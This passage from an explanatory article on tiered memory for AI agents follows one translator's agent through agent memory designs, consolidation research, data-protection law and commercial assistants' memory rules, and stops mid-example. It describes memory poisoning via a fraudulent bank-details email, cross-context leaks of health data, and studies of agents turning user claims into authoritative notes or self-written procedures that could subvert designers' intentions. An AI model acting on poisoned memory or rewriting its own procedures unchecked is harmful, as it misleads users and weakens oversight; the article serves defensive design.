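# Designing tiered memory for AI agents: what to keep, for how long, and under whose control

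## What an agent remembers and why designers divide it

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as sending an email, moving a calendar entry or paying an invoice. Many agents work for the same person over months, so they need some record of earlier sessions. Agent memory is the information that an agent's software stores outside the model and can supply to the model in a later session. Designers can keep all of it in one place under one set of rules, or divide it into tiers, each with its own rules on what the software may save, how long an entry lasts, and who may read, change or delete it.

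Consider Maya, a self-employed translator whose agent handles her mail, calendar and invoices. Within a few months the agent comes across six items:

- her preference for morning appointments, which she mentioned in passing
- her migraine diagnosis, from an exchange with her doctor's office
- the rate that one client pays her, which the two agreed to keep confidential
- her passport number, which she typed in to book a flight
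- an email giving "new bank details" for a supplier, which nobody has checked
- a procedure for filing expenses, which the agent worked out over several attempts

### Weights, context and stored memory

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article by Loomba and Leong (2026) for the law firm ZwillGen, separates three things that people call "memory". The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine its output. Maya's agent can translate French because of its weights. Developers freeze the weights when they release a model, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so nothing Maya types changes them. The second is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one moment. It holds the current conversation and whatever else the application adds, and the application has to supply that text again with each new message.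 The third is the information that the application saves for later, usually in an ordinary database. Tiers divide this stored information, which includes Maya's six items.

An entry in a database is far easier to look up, correct or delete than a single fact in a model's weights. Loomba and Leong write that because stored memory sits in identifiable, searchable records, the company that holds it may owe users access, correction and deletion, as it would with any other database of personal information. A larger context window does not make stored memory unnecessary, because the window's contents do not carry over to the next session unless the application saves them.

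*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts external stores of text as memory, but also a model's weights and cached internal states, which it calls "internal" memory. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design attaches a small module that updates its own weights during use while the main model stays frozen. Rules about single entries are difficult to apply to such a module because it has no separate entry for Maya's diagnosis that anyone could open or remove.

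### The life of one entry

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of stored information into six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, use in an action, sharing, and forgetting. Maya's preference for mornings can pass through all six.

In March, Maya tells the agent that she would rather take calls before lunch. The agent saves a short entry, "Maya prefers morning appointments", although she never asked it to. Nearly all memory entries in ChatGPT seem to be created this way, without a request. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the chat histories of 80 users and found an explicit request behind only 4% of them. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests worded differently, but probably not enough to change the overall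 finding.

The software stores the entry with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text. Related texts have embeddings that are close together, and OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* recommends measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between them. To find relevant memories, the software computes an embedding of the current request, ranks the stored entries by closeness to it, and copies the top few into the context window.

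Before anyone needs the entry, the software may consolidate it, which means turning raw records into shorter summaries, facts or procedures. ChatGPT does this with a background process that OpenAI introduced in April 2025 and calls "dreaming", which selects memories from past chats. In Maya's case, such a process might combine her remark with three months of calendar records and produce "Maya is unavailable in the afternoons". This is a derived memory, meaning an entry produced from other entries, and it makes a stronger claim than anything she said. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents' notes similarly sometimes expressed a user's claim with more confidence than the user had. The agents relied on the claim less after the experimenters edited the notes.

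In June a client asks for a call. The software retrieves the stored preference because it is similar to the request, and the agent offers Tuesday at 9:30 a.m. The client's own scheduling agent may then record that Maya likes mornings. When her routine changes in the autumn and she deletes the stored preference, the original conversation, the derived summary, the search index and the client's copy can all still contain it.

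Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe much of this cycle with three functions that act on a memory state M. A formation function F(M, φ) turns new material φ into candidate entries. An evolution function E merges these into the store, resolving conflicts and discarding what has little use. A retrieval function R(M, o, Q) selects what is relevant to the agent's current observation o and task Q. The scheme is deliberately general and leaves the structure of M open. It does not require the software to check where φ came from, how old an entry is, or who will see the result, so a designer who wants those checks has to add them.

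### What goes wrong in an undivided store

According to Joshi and Bogen in *What AI “remembers” about you is privacy’s next frontier*, most agents pool all data about a person in "single, unstructured repositories", including data that context, purpose or permissions may once have kept apart. Suppose Maya's agent works like this, and a client writes to ask why a translation came late. The software retrieves the entry about her migraines because it is closely related to a question about a missed deadline, and the agent drafts an apology that mentions her diagnosis. As Liu (2026) points out in *Authorization Before Context*, retrieval that ranks entries only by relevance takes no account of who may see them. The agent can reveal the confidential rate in the same way when a new client asks for a quote.

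A store like Maya's could easily end up holding a diagnosis. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants, even though OpenAI stated in its documentation that ChatGPT would not save sensitive details unprompted. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers used a model to label the entries, and its labels matched human annotators' labels 74% of the time on average.

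The supplier's bank details cause a different problem, because the email containing them may have come from a fraudster. Once the software reduces the email to a line with an account number, it looks just like the line beside it, "Pay supplier invoices within ten days", which is an instruction from Maya herself. At the next invoice, the software retrieves both lines and the agent pays, possibly weeks after Maya deleted the email. If the email was fraudulent, this is memory poisoning, which means getting false or harmful content stored so that it affects later sessions.

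Even her procedure for filing expenses can reveal a client's name and an invoice amount to anyone else who receives it, if the agent wrote it with a real invoice as the worked example. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a similar case in a research group. An agent learns one scientist's methods for crystallography experiments and writes them into a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals an unpublished line of research.

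Nothing in the undivided store expires, either. The passport number stays there after the flight, and eventually after the passport has expired. Old entries also become false. OpenAI gives the example of a note that a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is false once that Saturday has passed. Some systems do remove entries that the software hasn't used recently or often. Lin and colleagues warn that this can keep a planted entry that comes up often and delete a genuine one that nobody has needed lately.

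A stricter rule for the whole store would not solve these problems. If the software deleted everything after 30 days, the passport number would be gone, but Maya would also lose the expenses procedure and have to repeat her preference for mornings every month. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, measured a similar trade-off in retrieval. They gave seven models stored memories along with questions from PersistBench, a benchmark that includes 200 cases where memories from one part of a user's life may intrude on a question about another.

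| How the software supplied the memories | Unrelated memories affected the answer | Model failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, in one flat list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Only those above a similarity cut-off | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| All of them, under headings such as health or finance | about 47% | 20.7% |

The cut-off more than halved the leaks, but it also removed most of the benefit of having a memory. Grouping memories under headings, which a second model assigned and could add to, reduced leaks by 8.8 percentage points on average and made the models slightly better at using helpful memories. The test cases target this failure, so the rates are more useful for comparing rows than for estimating how often leaks happen in ordinary use. Grouping helps, but the model still receives the diagnosis with every question and has to disregard it. A tier with its own access rule can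 keep the diagnosis out of the context window when the task is an email to a client.

### Four goals for judging a design

Oversight means that someone responsible for the agent can find out what it stored and why it acted as it did. A manager or an auditor may do this for a company's agent, while Maya mostly does it for her own. If the agent pays the wrong account, she should be able to trace the payment to the entry that led to it, and that entry to the email it came from. This requires provenance, a record of where each entry came from. Liu's design allows such tracing by keeping the raw record, the derived memory and the exact text supplied to the model as separate, linked layers.

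User control means that people can see, correct and delete what an agent has stored about them, and stop it from saving more. That control is weaker if others can write to the same memory. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, ask whether a colleague, a spouse or a platform could add an entry about someone's preferences without that person's knowledge.

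Privacy means that the system should hold no more personal information than its purpose needs, which data-protection law calls data minimisation, and should disclose that information only where appropriate. Some of the people whose privacy is at stake have never used the agent, such as a client's employees named in Maya's mail.

Resistance to manipulation means preventing outsiders from changing the agent's later behavior by getting content into its memory, and being able to undo the damage when prevention fails.

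An agent that stored nothing would do well on all four, so a design also has to keep the memory useful. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy, forgets giving that instruction, and months later ends up in hospital after the agent orders lunch.

The goals can also conflict. Suppose the operator of Maya's agent backs up its memory on Monday. On Tuesday Maya deletes her diagnosis, and on Wednesday the fraudulent bank details enter the store. She discovers the fraud on Friday, and the operator restores Monday's backup. This removes the false details but also brings back the diagnosis, so recovery from manipulation has overridden a deletion that was hers to make. Lin and colleagues recognise this conflict and propose that restoring a memory must preserve every deletion and withdrawal of access made since the backup. The rule is sensible, but it requires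 the system to keep a record of what to remove, separate from the backup, without reproducing the deleted content in that record.

### Four ways of dividing memory

Designers can divide memory by kind, keeping records of particular events (episodic memory) apart from general facts (semantic memory) and ways of doing a task (procedural memory). The software can then treat Maya's expenses procedure differently from the email about bank details. Dividing by sensitivity sorts entries by the harm that disclosure could do, so her diagnosis and passport number fall under stricter rules than her preference for mornings. Dividing by permanence gives each tier a retention period, after which the software must delete an entry or someone must review it. Dividing by permission sets which principals (any person, organisation or agent whose identity and permissions the system recognises) may read or write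 each tier. The software can then keep one client's rate out of correspondence with another client and refuse to treat a stranger's email as an instruction from Maya.

None of this requires a separate database for each tier. Liu keeps one shared store and labels each entry with the people who were present when the agent recorded it. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues report, any one of three measures stopped leaks between users: splitting the store, filtering entries by owner during the search, or checking ownership on the results. Labels also make it easy to combine divisions, as real systems do. One design that Lin and colleagues describe attaches the source, version, sensitivity and time to every entry as the software writes it. The software could then label Maya's passport number as a highly sensitive fact, to be deleted after the flight and read only for booking travel.

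## Dividing memory by kind: events, facts and procedures

The division of memory by kind comes from psychologists' models of human memory. In 1968 Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin described memory as a series of stores, in which information from the senses passes into a small short-term store and some of it continues into a long-term one. Within long-term memory, Endel Tulving later distinguished episodic memory, such as Maya's memory of the appointment where she learned she has migraines, from semantic memory, such as her knowledge of the capital of France. Skills, such as typing, belong to procedural memory.

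Memories of events can become knowledge of facts. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of someone who hears several times that Paris is the capital of France and eventually knows it without recalling any of those occasions. After that, removing the memory of an occasion no longer removes its influence. Likewise, once an agent has stored a fact from an email, deleting its memory of the email does not delete the fact.

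### How Soar and ACT-R use the three kinds

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes on which developers can build agents for many different tasks. Its development began in the early 1980s. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes four main memories:

- Working memory holds the current situation, including what the agent perceives, its goals, and anything it has just retrieved.
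- Procedural memory holds if-then rules that respond to the contents of working memory.
- Semantic memory holds facts about the world and the agent, as a graph of linked symbols.
- Episodic memory holds snapshots of working memory in the order in which they occurred.

Suppose a Soar agent is filing Maya's expenses and receives a train ticket. Information moves through the system as follows:

1. The ticket's details enter working memory.
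2. All rules whose conditions match these details fire in parallel. Some propose actions, such as looking up the right category, and others rank the proposals.
3. A fixed procedure selects one action.
4. Further rules carry it out. To look something up, they place a cue in working memory, which is a partial description of the fact or event the agent needs.
5. Semantic or episodic memory returns the best match to working memory, where the rules can use it in the next cycle.

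Soar saves each kind of memory differently. It records an episode automatically after every decision, but saves a fact only when the agent deliberately stores one. It creates new rules through chunking. If no rule covers a ticket in a foreign currency, Soar opens a separate workspace where the agent can reason about the problem, perhaps by recalling how it handled an earlier ticket. Once the agent finds an answer, Soar traces back through the reasoning to find the features of the original situation that the answer depended on. Those features become the conditions of a new rule and the answer becomes its action, so the next foreign ticket triggers the rule directly.

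ACT-R, an architecture that researchers use mainly to model human behavior, keeps facts and experiences in a single store. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, notes that an ACT-R agent can record when something happened, but only by deliberately writing the time into the entry. New procedures take effect more slowly in ACT-R than in Soar, where a new rule is available at once. ACT-R can combine two rules that fired in sequence, but the combined rule starts with a low score and replaces the original pair only after the agent has learned it several times. This approach would suit Maya's expenses procedure, because one unusual invoice could not immediately change how the agent files all the others.

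Both architectures also keep metadata about their entries, such as how recently and how often the agent used them and what it derived them from. The agent's rules can neither read nor change this metadata. Laird describes its role in retrieval and learning, not security, but the separation would also be useful in an LLM agent. If the model can edit the provenance of its own notes, anyone who manipulates the model may be able to change it too.

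### CoALA applies the division to language agents

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) adapted these ideas to agents built on LLMs. Its framework, CoALA, has the same four memories. Working memory is a data structure that the software maintains and uses to assemble each prompt. The agent can retrieve entries from long-term memory into working memory, reason about them, and learn by writing the results to long-term memory.

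CoALA's procedural memory includes the model's weights and the agent's own code as well as any skills the agent has saved. Sumers and colleagues call writing to it "significantly riskier" than writing to episodic or semantic memory, because a new procedure can introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions. If Maya's agent records the wrong date for one receipt, it may get one expense claim wrong, or nobody may ever need the record. If it saves a procedure that applies the wrong tax rate, it repeats the mistake in every claim until someone notices.

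CoALA names the kinds of memory but leaves most of the rules for them open. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes it for treating both facts and events as "long-term memory", without distinguishing how the software updates them, who owns them or how they fade. The paper proposes keeping a fact until newer evidence replaces it, and letting the record of an event fade unless it leads to a lasting change in behavior. According to *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), CoALA also has no formal counterpart to chunking. The LLM can therefore write a general rule without any step that determines when the rule applies.

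Security is another gap. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) observes that work on cognitive architectures rarely addresses security, and that work on security rarely considers how an agent's memory is organised. This is unsurprising, because psychologists developed the categories to explain how one person remembers, so they did not need to cover who else has permission to read a memory.

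### MemGPT's tiers manage space

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) divided memory for a different reason, which was that context windows were small at the time. The original GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Operating systems handle a similar shortage of fast memory by "paging", or moving data between main memory and disk as programs need it. MemGPT moves text between the context window and outside storage in the same way.

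The context window contains read-only instructions, a block of key facts that the model can rewrite, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window, one database stores all past messages and another stores anything the model saves. When the window is about 70% full, the software warns the model, which can then save whatever seems important. When the window is full, the software removes some of the messages, for instance half, and writes a new summary from the previous one and the removed messages. The original messages remain in the first database, where the model can search for them.

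In an early test, Packer and colleagues asked GPT-4 about details from five earlier conversations. It answered 32.1% of the questions correctly when it had only a summary of the conversations, and 92.5% when MemGPT let it search the full record.

These tiers determine what is in the model's context and what it has to look up. Apart from the read-only instructions, they do not determine who may read or change an entry. The model searches and edits its memory on its own initiative, so it could put Maya's diagnosis beside her preference for mornings in the block of key facts, which is present in every task. It could also put the supplier's "new bank details" there. MemGPT has since become Letta, a framework for building agents that keep their state between sessions. Designers who use it still have to decide on permissions for each tier.

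### What consolidation does to the truth

An agent that divides memory by kind relies on consolidation to turn records of events into facts and procedures. In most current systems an LLM does this, and it can change what the records mean.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents carry users' claims into later sessions. They ran the 1,600 tasks in their benchmark, PASB, with sixteen models on two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user makes a questionable claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then clear the conversation and ask three neutral questions in a new session, so only the agent's own notes can carry the claim over. In one task, the user insists that throwing things away is never right, and the agent saves this as a preference. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for a client,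 the agent tells the client to catalog and keep everything.

In 38.8% of the runs that the researchers annotated, the agent's notes gave the claim more authority than the user had, by presenting it as a stable preference, a background fact or a reusable procedure. In 25.0%, the notes left out where the claim came from. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not, because some questions lead models to the same mistake without any memory of the claim. In the latest generation of four model families, both rates were lower but a gap remained, at 40.8% when the agent had saved the claim and 16.8% when it had not.

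The way the user framed a claim strongly affected whether the agent saved it. OpenClaw saved claims in 7% of runs when the user presented them as personal opinions, and in 77% when the user presented the same claims as a method for future tasks. For Hermes-Agent, the rates were 23% and 57%. Both frameworks were therefore more likely to save a procedure than an opinion, although a wrong procedure can do more damage. Mao and colleagues tested remedies with only one model. With that model under OpenClaw, a strong instruction against saving the claims reduced later reliance on them from 36.5% to 29.9%, slightly below the rate for runs that had saved nothing.

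Labelling entries by kind does not prevent this. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes a test prompt, inspired by the memory product Mem0, that tells a model to label each entry as a fact, preference, intention, rule or other, and to leave out provenance. A model given this prompt could label the supplier's new account number a "fact", which would make it look more reliable than the email did.

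Consolidation can also produce bad results from accurate records. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, describe the memory that an agent forms as

M = F(Φ(S, τ))

where S is the set of experiences that the system retains, τ is the order in which it processes them, Φ combines them into a history, and F is the consolidation procedure. In one of their tests they kept S and F the same and changed only τ. They used cases in which the agent had behaved as intended after consolidating the experiences in a baseline order.

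| Order of the same experiences | DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved as intended | Claude Sonnet 5 behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Designed to mislead | 42.1% | 62.4% |

Even a random order changed the behavior in roughly one case in five. So an auditor could find every record accurate and still miss the reason for a bad decision, unless the system had also logged the order of consolidation. The size of the effect depends on the consolidation procedure, and the tests used only one type of memory, so the percentages may not apply to other designs.

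The choice of which experiences to keep had a larger effect. DeepSeek behaved as intended in 96.2% of cases when it consolidated all the available experiences, but in only 28.8% when it received a misleading selection of them. The full set also contained more evidence, which may explain part of the gap.

None of this requires an attacker. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. It still solved all of them when it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the puzzles, but when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it could solve only slightly more than half by the tenth round.

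A further experiment separated the causes. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model rewrote its existing notes, 70.0% when it could only add notes and could not see the earlier ones, and 76.6% when the system kept the original records. Rewriting did the most damage, but the model had already lost some information when it first summarised the records. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven published memory frameworks, including Letta, and each one's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting.

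They found that models combined cases that did not belong together, fitted their lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples, and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. An LLM may write "file train tickets under travel", for example, without noting that this was right for only one client. Soar's chunking guards against dropped conditions by deriving a rule's conditions from the reasoning behind it. Hu and colleagues similarly warn that consolidation can lose exceptions and unusual events.

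These experiments mostly concern lessons and habits, so they are weaker evidence about facts such as Maya's passport number, which software can copy exactly without having a model rephrase it.

### Keeping the original record

Original records avoid many of these errors, but an agent cannot reread months of mail before every answer. Some recent designs therefore keep both the records and the consolidated notes. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), consolidation changes the agent's notes and procedures but leaves the recorded history unchanged. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each learned lesson to its evidence so the agent can check whether the lesson fits the current task.

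*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TierMem, which also has a way of deciding when the record is worth consulting. TierMem's lower tier is a log of the whole conversation, divided into pages of about 1,000 tokens that the software never changes. Its upper tier contains short summaries, each linked to the pages it is based on.

When a question arrives, TierMem retrieves the most relevant summaries. A small model called a router then decides whether they contain enough detail to answer it. For example, if a summary refers to "her home country" and the question is which country, the router should send the question to the log. The system reads the linked pages first, and if these are not enough, it searches the rest of the log for up to three rounds. It can then save what it found as a new summary, with links to the supporting pages.

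Zhu and colleagues trained the router by comparing answers based on summaries with answers based on the log. They rewarded it for correct answers and penalised it for consulting the log, with an extra penalty when the summaries would have been enough. They tested the system on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two benchmarks of questions about long conversation histories.

| Benchmark and measure | Summaries only | TierMem | Always the raw log |
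|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo: correct answers | 75.5% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| LoCoMo: input tokens per question | 260 | 3,980 | 7,398 |
| LoCoMo: seconds per question | 1.2 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| LongMemEval: correct answers | 67.8% | 75.2% | 80.8% |
| LongMemEval: input tokens per question | 380 | 4,895 | 7,298 |
| LongMemEval: seconds per question | 5.4 | 10.0 | 13.6 |

On LoCoMo, TierMem nearly matched the accuracy of the raw log in well under half the time. Zhu and colleagues report a 54.1% saving in input tokens, but this leaves out the tokens that the router reads. Including them, as the table does, reduces the saving to about 46%. TierMem did less well on LongMemEval, where the saving was about a third and accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points.

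When the system consulted the log on LoCoMo, it answered 81.7% of questions correctly with the links and 77.5% without them. The links also let an overseer trace a summary back to the original words.

However, the router identified only 71.7% of the LoCoMo questions for which the summaries were inadequate and the log was needed. It also checks for missing detail, not false information. A summary of the email about Maya's supplier could contain a complete account number, so the router might not consult the log. Even if it did, it would find the same number in the email. "Verified" in TierMem means that the log supports a statement, and the log can contain a fraudster's message. A payment needs a stricter rule, such as confirming any new bank details with the supplier by phone, however complete the summary looks.

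### What kind can and cannot decide

Knowing an entry's kind helps a designer choose a format for it and decide when someone should review it. One workable arrangement for Maya's agent would be:

| Kind | Example | Format | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An email arrived with "new bank details" | A dated record that consolidation cannot overwrite | When an important decision depends on it |
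| Fact | Maya prefers morning appointments | A current value with links to its sources | When new evidence conflicts with it |
| Procedure | How to file expenses | Numbered versions, each with the conditions under which it applies | Before first use and after every change |

The format for facts should also show which entries are out of date. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an old memory can affect an agent's answer even when the agent recognises the newer one, and it recommends marking old entries as replaced, contradicted or only of historical interest. Many of the failures it describes happen after the software has retrieved the right entry, when the model gives it too much weight or applies it too widely, so better storage alone cannot fix them.

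The main benefit of dividing memory by kind is better oversight, provided that every fact and procedure links to the events behind it. If Maya's agent starts declining afternoon calls, she can follow the links and see that the rule came from one remark and three months of calendar records.

Dividing memory by kind makes it easier for users to correct but can complicate deletion. Maya can check a page of facts far more easily than a year of messages, and she can correct "unavailable in the afternoons" without altering the record of what she said. But if she deletes a message, the facts and procedures derived from it stay the same unless the software follows the links to them. A log that nobody can change, like TierMem's, also makes erasure requests harder to honour.

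Separating events from facts can help against manipulation. The statement "an email gave this account number for the supplier" is true even if the email is a fraud, but "this is the supplier's account number" may be false. Designers must decide when the software may turn the first statement into the second. *H-Mem* (2026) requires at least two source entries before an event becomes a lasting memory, and it records conflicts between sources without picking a side. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a probation period in which new entries must pass checks before they reach long-term storage. Either rule would slow down a single fraudulent email, but a fraudster can send more than one. The software also needs to know who sent each email and whether that sender has authority over the supplier's account, and labeling an entry as an event or a fact doesn't record this information.

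Dividing memory by kind helps privacy the least. A full record of events includes the exchange with Maya's doctor and the names of her clients' employees, even when the agent needs only a few facts from them. Sensitive facts also remain mixed with ordinary ones. The instructions for *Mem-T* (2026), another memory system, define a single type of factual memory that covers a user's identity, preferences, possessions and constraints. It would include Maya's passport number, her migraine diagnosis and her preference for mornings. If the agent may read all her facts when it arranges a call, it can read the diagnosis too.

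## Deciding what may be saved, by sensitivity

Designers can sort entries by sensitivity before the software saves them, which is the safest point because nobody can leak an entry that was never saved. For each entry, the software can save it, ask the user first, save a less revealing version, or save nothing. Data-protection law already restricts these choices.

### The legal test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For Maya's agent, this is probably the company that runs it. Under the principle of data minimisation in Article 5(1)(c), personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)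 explains that adequate data is sufficient for the stated purpose and relevant data has a rational link to it. Maya's passport number therefore meets this standard when she books a flight that requires it, but not when the agent writes an invoice.

Article 9 adds a stricter rule for "special categories" of data. It prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The prohibition also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 9 GDPR Processing of special categories of personal data* lists an exception for when the person the data concerns explicitly consents to the processing for one or more specified purposes. Maya can give that consent for her migraine diagnosis. She cannot give it for a client's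 employee who mentions an illness in an email, so a setting she switches on does not cover what the agent learns about other people's health.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into a system's design. The text in The DPO Centre's *Data protection by design and by default* gives pseudonymisation as an example of a suitable measure, which means replacing identifying details with substitutes that only someone with separate information can reverse. Under the same article, default settings should be the most privacy-protective ones, according to ISW Legal's summary. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, so designers should check the wording in force. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the proposed changes in the text.

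Maryland has one of the strictest rules on sensitive data in the United States. Its Online Data Privacy Act took effect on October 1, 2025 and became enforceable in April 2026, according to Manohar and Grimm (2025) in *What You Need to Know About Maryland's New Data Privacy Law*. The act, as codified on Counsel Stack, bars companies from collecting, processing or sharing sensitive data unless this is "strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service" that the consumer requested. A company that doesn't meet this test may not process sensitive data even if the consumer consents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance*.

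The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) does not define "strictly necessary". Suppose Maya lives in Maryland and switches on a setting that lets her agent remember health topics. The provider could argue that the data is strictly necessary for a specific service she requested, remembering her health. A regulator could reply that she requested an assistant for mail and invoices, which works without the data. The act's definition of a consumer also excludes people acting in a commercial context, so it may protect Maya's messages to her doctor but not her dealings with clients.

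Neither Article 9 nor Maryland's definition of sensitive data lists passport numbers or bank account numbers. The ordinary rules still apply to both, but a designer who used either list to set the tiers would put Maya's passport number in the same tier as her preference for mornings.

### When the purpose is open-ended

Both laws require comparing the data with a purpose, but a general assistant's purpose has few limits. If the purpose is "to help Maya", almost any fact about her could be useful one day.

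On a strict reading, a purpose that broad is not acceptable. The European Commission advises organisations to process personal data only where they could not reasonably achieve the purpose another way. In its January 2026 early views on AI agents, the ICO warns about purposes "set too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks" and about agents that process more information than their instructions require. The law firm Wiggin highlights the ICO's concern about systems that retain information "just because it might be useful in the future". Another firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), advises organisations to define a specific purpose for each processing activity. Under this reading, the agent may use Maya's passport number to book a flight but needs a further reason to keep it, because it can ask her again.

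The law can also be read more permissively. Thomas Helbing's *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)* describes the principle as a review of the data against its purpose, with no absolute limit on volume. A provider could argue that remembering things between sessions is the service Maya chose. It could add that the law also requires data to be adequate, and that an agent ordering lunch without a record of the user's peanut allergy lacks adequate data.

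The disagreement is about whether "remember what may help later" counts as a specified purpose. The argument that it does is plausible for Maya's preference for mornings, because remembering it saves her from repeating herself and a leak would do little harm. The argument is much weaker for her diagnosis, because GDPR Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, however useful the data might be.

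A designer can avoid relying on either reading by dividing "help Maya" into named tasks, such as scheduling, invoicing, travel and expenses, and requiring every entry to name the task it serves. Her preference for mornings, for example, serves scheduling. The software would refuse an entry that serves no current task, or ask Maya what it is for. The agent would therefore lose some remarks that later turn out to be useful. The designer would also need a check on the model that assigns the tasks, since a model can usually find a task to justify saving an entry.

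### What Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini save

The consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, applies three different rules according to sensitivity. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* documented them as follows in August 2026:

| Information | Rule |
|---|---|
| Everyday context, such as the user's role, projects, working style, and the people and places in their life | Claude saves it by default |
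| Health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar topics | Claude saves it only after the user opts in, and shows a notice at each save |
| Government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status | Claude never saves it, even on request, and tells the user so |

A user can opt in through the settings or through a one-time notice that appears when Claude first declines to save something sensitive. The choice applies only to later conversations. If the user turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive entries it has saved. Older versions of the mobile app cannot display the notice, so Claude does not save the sensitive topic there. This is a sensible way to handle the failure because it results in less storage.

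The middle rule resembles Article 9, and the default resembles what Article 25 requires. The strictest rule covers identity and account numbers, which are not on Article 9's list but which a thief could use directly. Users cannot override this rule, so Maya cannot have Claude remember her passport number even if she travels often, and nobody can talk her into saving it.

These rules have two gaps that matter for Maya. They apply to memory entries, but on paid plans Claude can also search past conversations. The documented limits on that search cover projects and incognito chats, not sensitive topics, so a passport number she typed into an ordinary chat could still turn up. The rules also have no category for business secrets, and her client's confidential rate looks like everyday professional context, which Claude saves by default.

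OpenAI and Google give users general controls instead of separate rules for sensitive topics. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that memory can include sensitive information users share, and lists no categories that ChatGPT refuses to save. Depending on the plan and region, memory can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so it could use Maya's exchange with her doctor's office even if she never mentioned it in a chat. OpenAI suggests a non-personalized temporary chat for conversations that should not use or create memories. Its rules are stricter for healthcare workspaces, where the newer version of memory is off by default and OpenAI tells customers not to use it with patients' health information.

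Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) similarly states that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when Memory is on, and recommends temporary chats for anything users do not want it to remember. Google relies on consent as its legal basis for Memory in the EU and UK. Article 9 of the GDPR requires explicit consent for specified purposes, and consent to Memory as a whole is less specific than Claude's separate choice about sensitive topics.

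Temporary chats rely on the user to predict that a conversation will become sensitive. Maya might start by asking her agent to move a meeting and mention the migraine only in her third message. Temporary chats also don't help with incoming mail, whose contents she doesn't choose.

Another option is to save less detail. Before storing a location with a user's Gemini activity, Google enlarges it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. Similarly, instead of her diagnosis, Maya's agent could save "offer a new time without asking for a reason when Maya cancels", which would be enough for scheduling without mentioning her health.

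### Replacing sensitive text before it leaves the device

Sometimes an agent needs the exact value later, as with a passport number. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, propose a system that lets the user keep such values on her own device while a memory service in the cloud works with substitutes. It is a form of the pseudonymisation that Article 25 mentions. The system has four levels of sensitivity:

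| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| PL1 | Information that neither identifies a person nor ordinarily causes much harm | Preferences, habits |
| PL2 | Information that can identify, locate or trace a person | Names, contact details, detailed addresses |
| PL3 | Information whose disclosure could cause significant harm | Medical data, financial records, government document numbers |
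| PL4 | Secrets that someone could use immediately to gain access | Passwords, verification codes, private keys |

Chen and colleagues explain the third level partly by reference to the GDPR's special categories, which they say include financial accounts and location. Article 9, which defines them, lists neither, so the level is a judgment about harm rather than a legal classification.

Suppose Maya writes, "Book the Lisbon flight, my passport number is", followed by the number. The system handles her message in this order:

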